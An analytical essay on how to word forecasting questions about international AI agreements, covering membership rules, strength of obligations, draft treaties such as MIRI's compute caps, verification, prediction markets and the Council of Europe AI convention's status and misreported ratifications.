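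An AI agreement could have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers carry out 100 units of frontier training in a year. American companies do 75, Chinese companies 15, companies from a group of 100 other states 6, and companies from the rest of the world 4. Suppose also that each agreement regulates all frontier training by its members' companies and that everyone complies.

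An agreement between the United States and China would cover 90% of frontier training, compared with 6% for an agreement among the 100 states.

The result depends partly on whether the rules apply by company or by location. Suppose American companies do a fifth of their training, or 15 units, in data centres in the 100 states. If each agreement applied only to training on its members' territory, the 100-state agreement would cover 21% (6 + 15) and the two-country agreement would cover 75% (60 + 15), still more than three times as much. The 100-state agreement would cover more only if much more training moved abroad, which might happen if the two countries adopted strict rules and the others did not.

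Countries that host little frontier training could still affect it through the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could, for example, agree to sell only to buyers who accept inspections. Such an agreement might not count as a treaty between states, because most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

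Supporters of the nuclear ban reply that a treaty can change behaviour beyond its parties. When many states declare a weapon illegal, using it does more harm to any state's reputation, and banks and pension funds may stop investing in its makers. The usual example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, yet the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared, and for years the United States largely stopped using them.

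That history gives the reply some support, but it also shows the limits of such norms. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, the United States sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty. Norms against an AI practice might be weaker still, because a training run is harder to detect than a minefield. A forecaster who thinks a treaty will build norms can test this by asking whether a named country outside the treaty will change its policy by a certain date, which the number of parties would not show.

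### Membership rules in forecast questions

A question can require particular parties instead of a minimum number of them. The Metaculus question on a new AI safety organisation, for example, requires at least three G7 countries to take part. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rule would exclude WAICO as it now stands, however many non-G7 countries joined, as well as a small regional body outside the G7.

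The rule does not guarantee that the countries with the main frontier developers take part. China is not in the G7, and of the 35 possible groups of three G7 countries, 20 leave out the United States. An organisation founded by Canada, Italy and Japan would be enough. This may be intentional, since such a body could still do useful research or testing. But it makes the 40% forecast from October 2025 weak evidence of whether the United States and China will cooperate.

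"Participation" could mean full membership, funding or a seat as an observer. If the European Union joined the organisation as a single member, people could also disagree about whether France, Germany and Italy were all taking part through it or no G7 country had joined. The writer could avoid this by requiring each country to be a member in its own right, or by stating that the Union's membership counts for all three.

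A question about frontier development could name the United States and China. This is easy to check, but like a fixed compute threshold it may go out of date, because another country could have a leading developer by 2035. The question could instead require the home countries of the five top-ranked developers on the closing date to join, but it would then need a rule for companies with more than one home country. Epoch AI's data, for example, lists the United Kingdom as a home country of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A treaty might need British membership to count if the rule used the location of the headquarters, but American membership would be enough for Google DeepMind if it used the parent company.

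## Whether an agreement must limit AI development

An agreement can cover frontier models and bind both the United States and China without stopping anyone from building anything. Some people would still call it substantive if it required governments to do something demanding, such as testing every model before release. Others would count only an agreement with a development limit, meaning a rule that forbids, caps or sets conditions on building certain AI systems.

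### Six kinds of obligation

The table arranges possible obligations roughly from weakest to strongest, with an invented clause for each.

| Obligation | Model clause | What a state would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | "The Parties shall meet at least once a year to discuss the risks of advanced AI." | Appoint officials and send them to the meeting |
| Notify incidents | "Each Party shall notify the others within 24 hours of any AI incident that could cause serious harm abroad." | Staff a contact point and make companies report incidents quickly |
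| Share test results | "Each Party shall give the others the results of its safety tests of frontier models within 30 days." | Obtain results from developers and agree on how to protect trade secrets |
| Test or license before release | "No Party shall permit the release of a frontier model without the approval of its testing authority." | Pass a law, fund an authority and let it refuse |
| Cap training | "No Party shall conduct or permit a training run of more than 10^24 operations." | Stop larger runs and find out who has enough chips for one |
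| Ban certain systems | "No Party shall develop artificial superintelligence or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so." | End government and company projects that aim at it |

Accounts differ on what the US and China agreed about AI at their September 2026 summit. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the two countries agreed only to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments". However, the two governments' written lists recorded an agreement to establish an incident channel. If a forecast question had asked whether the summit would produce a new AI commitment, Greer's remark would have supported a no and the written lists a yes.

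A government could avoid a duty to share test results by running no tests, a loophole that mandatory testing would close. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, along with a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call did not itself create a duty to test.

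Under a pure testing rule, a company could release a model that had failed its tests, whereas a licensing authority could refuse to allow the release. But a licensing rule that covers only release does not limit development, since the company could still train the model and use it internally. Licensing limits development only if developers need approval to start or continue training.

The order in the table is rough, because strength also depends on the details. For example, a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would restrict most governments less than a licensing system would, and a cap of 10^30 operations would not stop anyone today.

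### Legalization and depth

Political scientists have two well-known ways to measure how substantive an agreement is. One of them, from *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott et al., 2000), separates three features. Obligation is how firmly a rule binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give third parties, such as courts or inspectors, to interpret and apply it. Each feature is a matter of degree, and an agreement can have a lot of one and little of another.

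In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined a treaty's depth as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them.

A vague treaty clause and a precise voluntary promise show how these measures differ. A hypothetical treaty could include the clause "Each Party shall take appropriate measures to promote the safe development of AI." By contrast, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and the leaders of AI companies set deadlines for four goals of a non-binding accord. The companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs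 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is not an international agreement, but states could make a similar promise to each other.

| Measure | Vague treaty clause | Deadline for hiring auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High | Low |
| Precision | Low, since "appropriate" could mean almost anything | Fairly high, with a named step and a date |
| Delegation | None, unless the treaty lets a court or other body interpret it | Low, since auditors would examine the companies but not enforce the accord |
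| Depth | Close to zero | Varies by company |

Someone who cares only about legal force would prefer the treaty clause, even though almost any government could claim to be complying with it already. The auditor deadline could have more effect, but perhaps not much more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that frontier developers often worked with private evaluators voluntarily. Such a company could meet the deadline by signing a new contract with the same evaluator.

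"Substantive" is closer in meaning to depth than to legalization, but depth, like effectiveness, is hard to put into resolution criteria. Question writers could instead use whether the agreement forbids something that a developer in a member country did during the year before signature. A cap of 10^24 operations on training would easily meet this test. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more operations than that, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group.

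This test would wrongly exclude a ban on something nobody has built yet. If companies were about to build superintelligence, a treaty that stopped them would be very deep. The question could therefore also count activities that a developer has publicly said it plans.

### The argument for counting only limits

Some people would count only agreements that limit dangerous AI development. They often want a forecast of AI agreements because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they believe only such limits would make that less likely.

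Some people want the forecast for other reasons. A company may want to know which rules it will have to follow, and a diplomat may want to know whether rivals can agree on anything about AI. For them, a treaty on reporting incidents would be important news. Their needs don't show that the worried forecaster is wrong, but they do mean that a question should make its purpose clear.

The claim that only limits reduce the risk is more controversial. MIRI argues for it on the grounds that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, or can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Testing may not be an adequate substitute for limits. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which said that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

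But other measures could still prevent some disasters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule requiring developers to test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. A channel for communicating about incidents might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. International limits may also be unnecessary in some scenarios. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that if export controls and strong security preserved the US lead, the US government could for a time control frontier development through domestic law.

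Limits on AI development can also fail. In its own draft, MIRI estimates that a US–China halt without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The claim that only limits help is therefore too strong. It is more plausible that limits would help most against losing control of AI, which is a good reason to forecast them separately but not to treat all other agreements as irrelevant.

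An agreement that doesn't limit AI development could make later limits more likely, even if only limits would reduce the risk. The main precedent is the protection of the ozone layer.

### How the ozone treaties went from research to limits

The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer committed states mainly to cooperate on research. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the convention set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage ozone. Those limits came two years later in a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol.

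| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention |
| September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol, with limits on the main chemicals |
| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| July 1989 | The first limit, a freeze on consumption, starts to apply |
| June 1990 | The parties agree to phase out the main chemicals completely |

In 1984, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that states would reach a binding agreement on the ozone layer by the end of 1985, even though that agreement didn't require any government to reduce anything. For a forecaster who cared about the ozone layer itself, the better date would be September 1987, when states agreed on the first limits, or July 1989, when those limits began to apply. The 1985 agreement is still worth recording in a separate question, as a possible early sign of stricter rules.

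It is unclear how much weight to give that sign. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after states adopted the Convention. The discovery might have led to limits even without the Convention, although the Convention gave governments a place to negotiate them. Climate treaties are a less encouraging example. States adopted a framework convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for industrialised countries, and the United States never ratified it.

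A forecaster can look for signs that a framework will lead to limits on AI development. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas for a framework convention on AI that would list its future protocols and set timelines for negotiating them. A framework that set a 2029 deadline for a protocol on frontier training would be better evidence of coming limits than one that only provided for annual meetings.

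Finke doubts that AI negotiators should follow the ozone order, in which a framework without limits came first and limits came later. Ozone loss was slow and roughly linear, which left time for research before limits, but AI development is much faster. Finke would therefore put the limits in the first agreement and leave the conditions for relaxing them until later. If governments took this advice, the first treaty would already be strict, and forecasters would have no earlier framework to treat as a warning.

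### What limits look like in draft treaties

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system met that definition, so the draft limits training compute instead. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed when the agreement took effect. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller runs would need no permission.

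The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, three times the cap. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in around a week. The draft would require anyone with a larger cluster to move it to a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. It also restricts research on better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without exceeding the cap.

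The United States and China would control the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would monitor training and could order a pause. Its director could change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had the same caps but different institutions. An International Superintelligence Agency would have run the treaty under a council of 15 states that would have decided most matters by majority vote. If the agency did not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the run could go ahead. The later draft gives the two countries more power and an international body less. A question that required "an international agency with the power to stop training" might resolve as yes for the earlier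 version but be disputed for the later one.

The wording also changed from saying that each party "shall not" develop superintelligence to saying that it "does not". Someone who looked only for "shall" could underestimate how firmly the later version is meant to bind its parties.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" under which models above a compute threshold would go through audits during development. Governments' AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. The treaty would not stop any training run on the day it took effect, but if a government's institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused. Ideally, the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China to be effective.

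Whether the conditional treaty limits development depends on how a forecasting question treats powers that are never used. The treaty makes building a model conditional on passing the audits, so it meets the definition of a development limit. But if the institutes never found an unacceptable risk, companies could build everything they had planned. A forecaster who wants to know whether training will stop would also need to ask about the first pause order.

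Scholefield and colleagues list proposals with compute thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 operations. The highest is 10,000 times the lowest, yet any of them would satisfy a question about "a treaty that sets a compute threshold." The question could instead require a cap below the compute used in the largest publicly known training run at the time of signature.

Finke recommends that the cap in such an agreement last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising it. If the parties could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started to catch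 up.

MIRI expects a halt to last much longer, potentially decades. The difference matters for questions with distant deadlines. If a five-year cap took effect in 2028 and the parties did not renew it, "Will a cap be in force on 31 December 2035?" would resolve no, while "Will a cap enter into force before 2036?" would resolve yes. Finke also notes that a compute cap alone would not pause AI progress, because data and algorithms would still improve. A question about a "pause in AI development" could therefore exclude a strict cap on training.

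### The red lines call and its 2026 deadline

Some campaigners have asked for bans without writing a full treaty. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state.

Governments had not met that target by 6 December 2026. In late November the UN Secretary-General was still urging them to establish safeguards within a year, almost a year past the call's deadline, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The Paris Call contains promises about testing and shutdown mechanisms, but no common limits. With 25 days left and no known text under negotiation, governments will almost certainly miss the target.

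The answer is less obvious under a narrower reading of "red line". The US–China understanding that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons is arguably a red line, although they reached it in 2024, before the call. The agreement on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in November 2026 could be another, if China confirmed it. But the call is for red lines that are operational and have "robust enforcement mechanisms", and neither understanding has such mechanisms.

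Supporters of the call have described its goal as a political agreement, which would not be legally binding, yet they want it to be precise and well enforced, which is an unusual combination of the features of legalization. A forecast question that required a treaty would be stricter than the call because a treaty is legally binding, but it could also be looser because a treaty might contain a ban with no enforcement.

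### Whether to require verification and enforcement

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the best argument for requiring verification. It bans a whole class of weapons but has no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. A forecast of a binding ban would have been correct even though the ban did not stop the Soviet programme.

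Verification could also affect whether states agree in the first place. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot check that rivals are doing the same. They describe six ways to check, any one of which could in principle be enough if fully developed:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
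- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

States could use the last three with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The technical methods still needed substantial research in 2025 before inspectors could rely on them.

Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they studied would need years of work. They were more hopeful about physical inspections, which could begin immediately if governments allowed foreign inspectors into their data centres. A question that required automatic monitoring through chips might therefore be unable to resolve as yes for several years, even if the United States and China wanted a deal. The outcome of a question that accepted inspections would depend more on politics.

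Requiring verification can also make a question harder to settle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, but each state negotiates the details separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. If an AI treaty followed this model, someone resolving the question on the day of signature would find a promise of inspections but no inspection system. Under the US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972, each side relied on its own satellites rather than inspections, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A workable criterion would be that the text must require or protect some regular means of checking compliance, even if it is not operating yet. That would include the nuclear agreements and exclude the Biological Weapons Convention.

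Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishments, because states gain more by cheating. MIRI's draft accordingly responds to violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows countries to go further to disrupt a dangerous project. But New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, had inspections but no penalties. A government that suspected a violation could raise it in a joint commission or withdraw. A forecasting question that required penalties would exclude a US–China AI treaty modeled on New START, the closest precedent. For most purposes, it would be better to require verification and ask about penalties in a separate question.

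### How four conditions narrow one market

Manifold's market on a moratorium on frontier AGI development does require enforcement. It resolves as yes only if an agreement or set of coordinated policies meets four conditions before 2034. The market stood at 23% on 25 March 2026.

To meet the condition on substance, an agreement must pause or ban training beyond a capability threshold, or set strict limits clearly meant to prevent AGI. Agreements only to talk, notify or share test results don't qualify. The scope condition requires the rule to apply to frontier systems and not only to narrow uses.

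If the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom do not all adopt the moratorium, those that do must back up their promise to enforce it on everyone else. They must apply diplomatic pressure, such as sanctions, and state credibly that they would go further. A treaty in which the United States and China only capped their own training would not meet this condition on actors.

The enforcement condition requires real mechanisms, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties. It partly repeats the other conditions, because the substance condition already requires the rule to be "binding or enforced" and a smaller group already has to threaten outsiders.

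Suppose there is a 40% chance (an invented number) of an agreement that meets the substance condition. Each further condition lowers the chance of an agreement that meets them all.

| Condition added | Chance of meeting it, given the earlier ones | Chance of meeting all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | – | 40% |
| Scope | 90% | 36% |
| Actors | 70% | 25% |
| Enforcement | 90% | 23% |

In this example, someone who quoted the market's 23% as the chance of any binding limit on AI training would understate that chance by 17 percentage points. The enforcement condition lowers the probability only a little because most agreements that meet the earlier conditions already have some enforcement. It would lower the probability more if traders expected agreements like the one Finke analyses. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign, and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations.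 Such a cap could be strict and still fail the market's enforcement condition. It might also fail the condition on actors, because the European Union is not a NATO member and could be missing from the treaty.

An option in another market, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, has fewer conditions. It requires an agreement signed by at least the United States and China that restricts frontier research to reduce the risk of extinction, but it does not require enforcement or British or EU participation. It stood at 6% on 10 March 2026, mainly because its deadline is the end of 2026. If the monthly chance stayed constant, 6% over those ten months would grow to about 45% by the end of 2033 (1 − 0.94^9.6), roughly twice the price of the moratorium market.

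That calculation is only illustrative, because the chance is unlikely to stay constant and traders in play-money markets have little reason to correct the price of an unlikely outcome. Someone could measure how much a condition such as enforcement matters by opening two questions that are identical except that only one requires it.

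## Whether the Council of Europe AI convention counts

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is legally a treaty, and the United States has signed it. It is not in force, and it does not itself cap or ban anything. Anyone who writes a forecast question about a "binding AI agreement" has to decide whether the convention counts, which depends on details of its text that news reports usually leave out.

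### Who negotiated it

A Council of Europe committee began studying in 2019 whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second committee negotiated the text from 2022. All 46 member states took part, along with the European Union and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia, the Holy See and five Latin American countries, including Mexico and Argentina. China was not involved. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry attended as observers. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

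The negotiators almost certainly meant to write a treaty. The ministers had asked for a "binding legal instrument", according to the explanatory report published with the text (Council of Europe, 2024). Most of the duties use "shall", states must ratify the convention to join it, and the Council's Secretary General is the depositary.

The word "framework" in the convention's title means that it sets general principles that later agreements can supplement. Its parties could in theory add a protocol on frontier training.

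### What parties have to do

Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to the convention. The drafters chose "maintain" so that a state could rely on its existing laws. The explanatory report adds that administrative measures and non-binding guidance can be enough, and that the convention is not meant to create new human rights.

The convention sets out seven principles, covering dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. The text (Council of Europe, 2024) commits parties to some of these more firmly than others. Parties "shall adopt or maintain" measures to protect privacy, but need only take measures "as appropriate" on reliability. On safe innovation, each party "is called upon" to allow supervised spaces for testing AI, and this wording is so weak that a violation would be hard to prove.

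Article 16 sets more specific duties on risk. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after any significant change.

Article 16 also contains the convention's only mention of a ban. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium, ban or other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could consider a ban on live facial recognition in public places, decide against it and still comply. The Council of Europe's overview of the convention calls such bans "red lines". Unlike the red lines that campaigners wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026, these could differ between countries, and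 they concern how people use AI rather than what companies build.

Articles 14 and 15 cover people affected by AI systems. If a welfare office rejects someone's claim based on an AI system's assessment, for example, the state must ensure that records exist of how the office used the system, that the person can get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to an authority. These duties apply only if a system significantly affects human rights, and each party decides what counts as significant. Parties must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The explanatory report gives chatbots on government websites as an example, and excludes cases where telling people would defeat the purpose of using the system, as in some police work.

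Each party must empower one or more independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance. It must also report to a Conference of the Parties, which represents all the parties, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help to settle disputes. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and it cannot inspect a company or penalise a state. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, they must try to settle the matter through negotiation or other peaceful means, but neither can take the other to court without its agreement.

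The convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. A federal government that makes this reservation must still apply the convention itself. Where only its constituent states have the power to act, it need only inform them and encourage them to act. This could matter for the United States, where states such as California have passed much of the law on AI. Any party can leave the convention with about three months' notice.

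### Article 3 and its exemptions

Article 3 determines which activities the convention covers.

| Activity | What a party must do |
|---|---|
| Use of AI by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| Use of AI by other companies | Address the risks, by a method the party chooses |
| Protection of national security | Nothing under the convention, though other international law still applies |
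| National defence | Nothing |
| Research and development before a system is available for use | Almost nothing, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

Public authorities include every level of government, from ministries to town councils. A company that runs a benefits system under a government contract acts on the government's behalf, so a party to the convention must apply it to that work.

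For other companies, each party can either apply Chapters II to VI of the convention, which contain the duties described above, or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time. According to the explanatory report, parties must address private-sector risks either way, but they do not necessarily need a new law and may use voluntary measures. A government could therefore cite a code of conduct that its AI companies had agreed to follow. The drafters expected parties that chose the looser option to develop their approach over time, but the convention does not require them to.

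The exemption for national security depends on the purpose of an activity, not on who carries it out. If a company used a model to analyse intercepted messages for an intelligence agency, its government would not have to apply the convention to that work. The convention would still cover the company if it sold the same model to a hospital. It would also cover ordinary police work, unless national security was at stake. The convention excludes defence entirely. The drafters copied this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's work, so negotiations over AI were unlikely to remove it.

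The research exemption matters most for frontier models. While a company is training a model that nobody outside can use, the convention requires almost nothing of the company's government, although parties should still exchange information about serious risks that come to light in research. The drafters intended that models should in principle comply with the convention once they are available for use, "including in regard to their design and development". A government might therefore have to ask how a company built a model, but only after the company had finished it.

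Article 3 does not define "made available for use". A company could run its strongest model internally for months, with thousands of employees using it to write code or do research. Lawyers could disagree about whether that model had been made available and was therefore covered. If internal use does not count, the convention would miss some of the most capable models, since companies such as Anthropic have models they have not released.

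### How the EU, Norway and Ukraine used their choice

By October 2026, three signatories had declared how they would deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces all three declarations.

| | European Union | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 May 2026, on ratification | 5 September 2024, on signature | 15 May 2025, on signature |
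| Choice | Apply Chapters II to VI | Apply Chapters II to VI | Take other appropriate measures |
| How | Through the EU's AI Act | Not stated | Not stated |
| Territory | Where the EU treaties apply | Not stated | Excludes areas under Russian occupation |

Norway's declaration is the broadest, because it covers the "activities of private actors" without qualification. The EU's covers companies that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the Union. It does not mention developing them. But the EU backs its promise with a detailed law, including fines for companies that break it, whereas Norway has not yet ratified the convention and its declaration names no law. Ukraine promises only to take measures consistent with the convention's purpose, so its declaration does not show what a Ukrainian company would have to do.

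The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models and report serious incidents. The EU adopted these rules before it signed the convention, and they would remain in force if the EU left the convention, so they are weak grounds for arguing that the convention regulates frontier models in Europe.

The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have made no declaration and do not have to make one until they ratify. Until then, nobody can know how far the convention would apply to the companies that build most frontier models outside China.

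### Two ratifications out of five

The Dutch database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 23 October 2026. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the depositary's own list, shows that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified the convention on 28 October. Its November list has no further entry for the convention up to the 9th.

Fifteen of the signatories are member states of the Council of Europe. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name. That leaves out France, Germany and Italy, so only four of the seven G7 countries have signed.

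Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council. The EU's ratification counts towards the five because the EU is a signatory, but not towards the three, even though every EU country is a member state. Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification counts towards both. Unless another ratification arrived after 9 November, the convention needs three more, at least two of them from member states. Fourteen member states have signed but not ratified. A state's size makes no difference, so ratifications by Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring the convention into force.

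The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last required ratification arrives. If the three missing ratifications had all arrived on 6 December 2026, the wait would end on 6 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, as it would for any other day in December. To be in force before 1 January 2030, the convention would need the last ratification by about the end of August 2029.

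The AI convention's progress toward entry into force is not unusually slow. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which also required five ratifications, including three by member states, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004, a little over two and a half years later. The AI convention would take almost exactly as long if it entered into force in April 2027. The Council's 1981 convention on data protection took more than four years.

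The Council of Europe's overview lists the EU under "Parties", but strictly speaking, the convention has no parties until it enters into force. Someone relying on the overview could therefore conclude that the EU was "party to a binding AI treaty", and a treaty lawyer could disagree.

### False reports that it was in force

Werner's August 2025 update on the website of the auditing company BABL AI mistakenly gave 1 November 2025 as the convention's date of entry into force. One copy lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway as having ratified the convention, and another adds Moldova.

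*Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification*, an unsigned web article dated 7 March 2026, made the larger claim that more than 30 countries had ratified, including the United States after a "landmark bipartisan" Senate vote. The table checks the main countries in both reports against the Dutch database.

| Country | Reported as ratified by | Official record in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
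| United Kingdom | Both | Signed 5 September 2024, not ratified |
| France | Both | Not signed |
| Norway | Werner | Signed 5 September 2024, not ratified |
| Moldova | Werner, in one copy | Signed 5 September 2024, not ratified |
| United States | The 2026 article | Signed 5 September 2024, not ratified |
| Japan | The 2026 article | Signed 11 February 2025, not ratified |
| Germany, Italy and Spain | The 2026 article | Not signed |

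Every one of these ratifications is false. Bosnia and Herzegovina's ratification came later and does not rescue either report.

A careful reader could have caught both errors without looking up each country. Entry into force on 1 November 2025 would have required the fifth ratification to arrive in July 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's log of changes has no entries between late May, when it recorded Ukraine's signature, and 1 October, when it recorded Uruguay's. The EU was also at an early stage that summer, as the European Commission had proposed joining the convention only on 3 June 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)265* (2025).

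The article's claim of 30 ratifications could not have been true, because only signatories can ratify the convention and there were 19 in March 2026. The article also said countries in Latin America and Africa were depositing instruments of accession, but states cannot accede until the convention is in force. The first ratification, by the EU, was still ten weeks away.

Both reports contain accurate details that make the errors harder to notice. Werner's original 2024 story gets the threshold right, and the 2026 article correctly describes the Conference of the Parties and the public's right to contest AI decisions. A forecaster who checked only whether an article seemed well informed might have believed the errors in either one.

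### The case that the convention counts

Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council of Europe's Secretary General in 2024, called the convention an open treaty "with a potentially global reach", JURIST reported. When it announced the convention's adoption, the Council of Europe stressed that the treaty covers AI systems from design to retirement and that countries outside Europe can join.

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, made a more practical argument. He said Meta was withholding its latest Llama model from the EU because of the EU's AI Act, which had divided opinion. He therefore welcomed "a baseline which goes beyond just individual territories", according to Computing's *UK signs AI agreement with EU and USA*.

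Supporters are plainly right about the convention's legal form. It is a treaty about AI in general rather than one use of it, and its parties will have duties under international law. Supporters are also right that such treaties can spread. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention now has more than 70 parties, including the United States and Japan.

The claim of global reach needs qualifying, because only the Council's members, the EU and the eleven other states that helped to negotiate the convention can sign it. Under Article 31, any other country needs an invitation from the Committee of Ministers to join. The Committee can issue one only after the convention enters into force, by a two-thirds majority and with the unanimous consent of the parties, so a single party could block a country such as India or Brazil.

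Kyle's baseline is also lower than it sounds, because each party to the convention chooses how to deal with private companies. Meta could face the AI Act in one country and a voluntary code in another while both governments complied, so the convention would not have removed the difference Kyle was complaining about.

### The case that it does not

Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* paraphrased Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, as arguing that the convention's opt-in nature made it "not especially legally binding". Reiners also criticised the national security exemption, giving the example of Israel, a signatory, whose use of AI to choose targets in Gaza would be unaffected. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who followed the drafting for civil society groups, told Reuters in 2024 that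 the duties were so broad and had so many caveats that she doubted anyone could enforce them.

If "opt-in" means that states are free to stay out, the objection applies to every treaty. The objection is stronger if it refers to the choice parties have over private companies, but a party that did nothing about private-sector risks would still violate the convention. Reiners and Fanucci show that the convention requires little, but not that it is non-binding.

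The convention demands less of some parties than of others. The EU will implement it through the AI Act, which was already law, so ratification probably changes almost nothing inside the Union. Reiners thought that the EU's motive was to spread the AI Act's approach to other countries. The convention could change more in a country outside the EU, such as Bosnia and Herzegovina, which may have to create new ways for people to contest AI decisions. Someone who cares about the rights of welfare claimants could reasonably call that substantive.

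The convention sets no threshold of compute or capability, exempts most research, leaves out defence and does not include China, so a researcher who worries about frontier models could object to counting it. The Council of Europe itself writes that the convention "does not regulate technology". The drafters' task was to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so these omissions are not failures on their part.

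### Verdicts on six wordings

The table applies six common wordings to the convention as it stood on 6 December 2026, assuming that no ratification arrived after 9 November.

| Wording | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States have adopted an AI treaty | Yes | The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024 |
| The United States has signed an AI treaty | Yes | It signed on 5 September 2024 |
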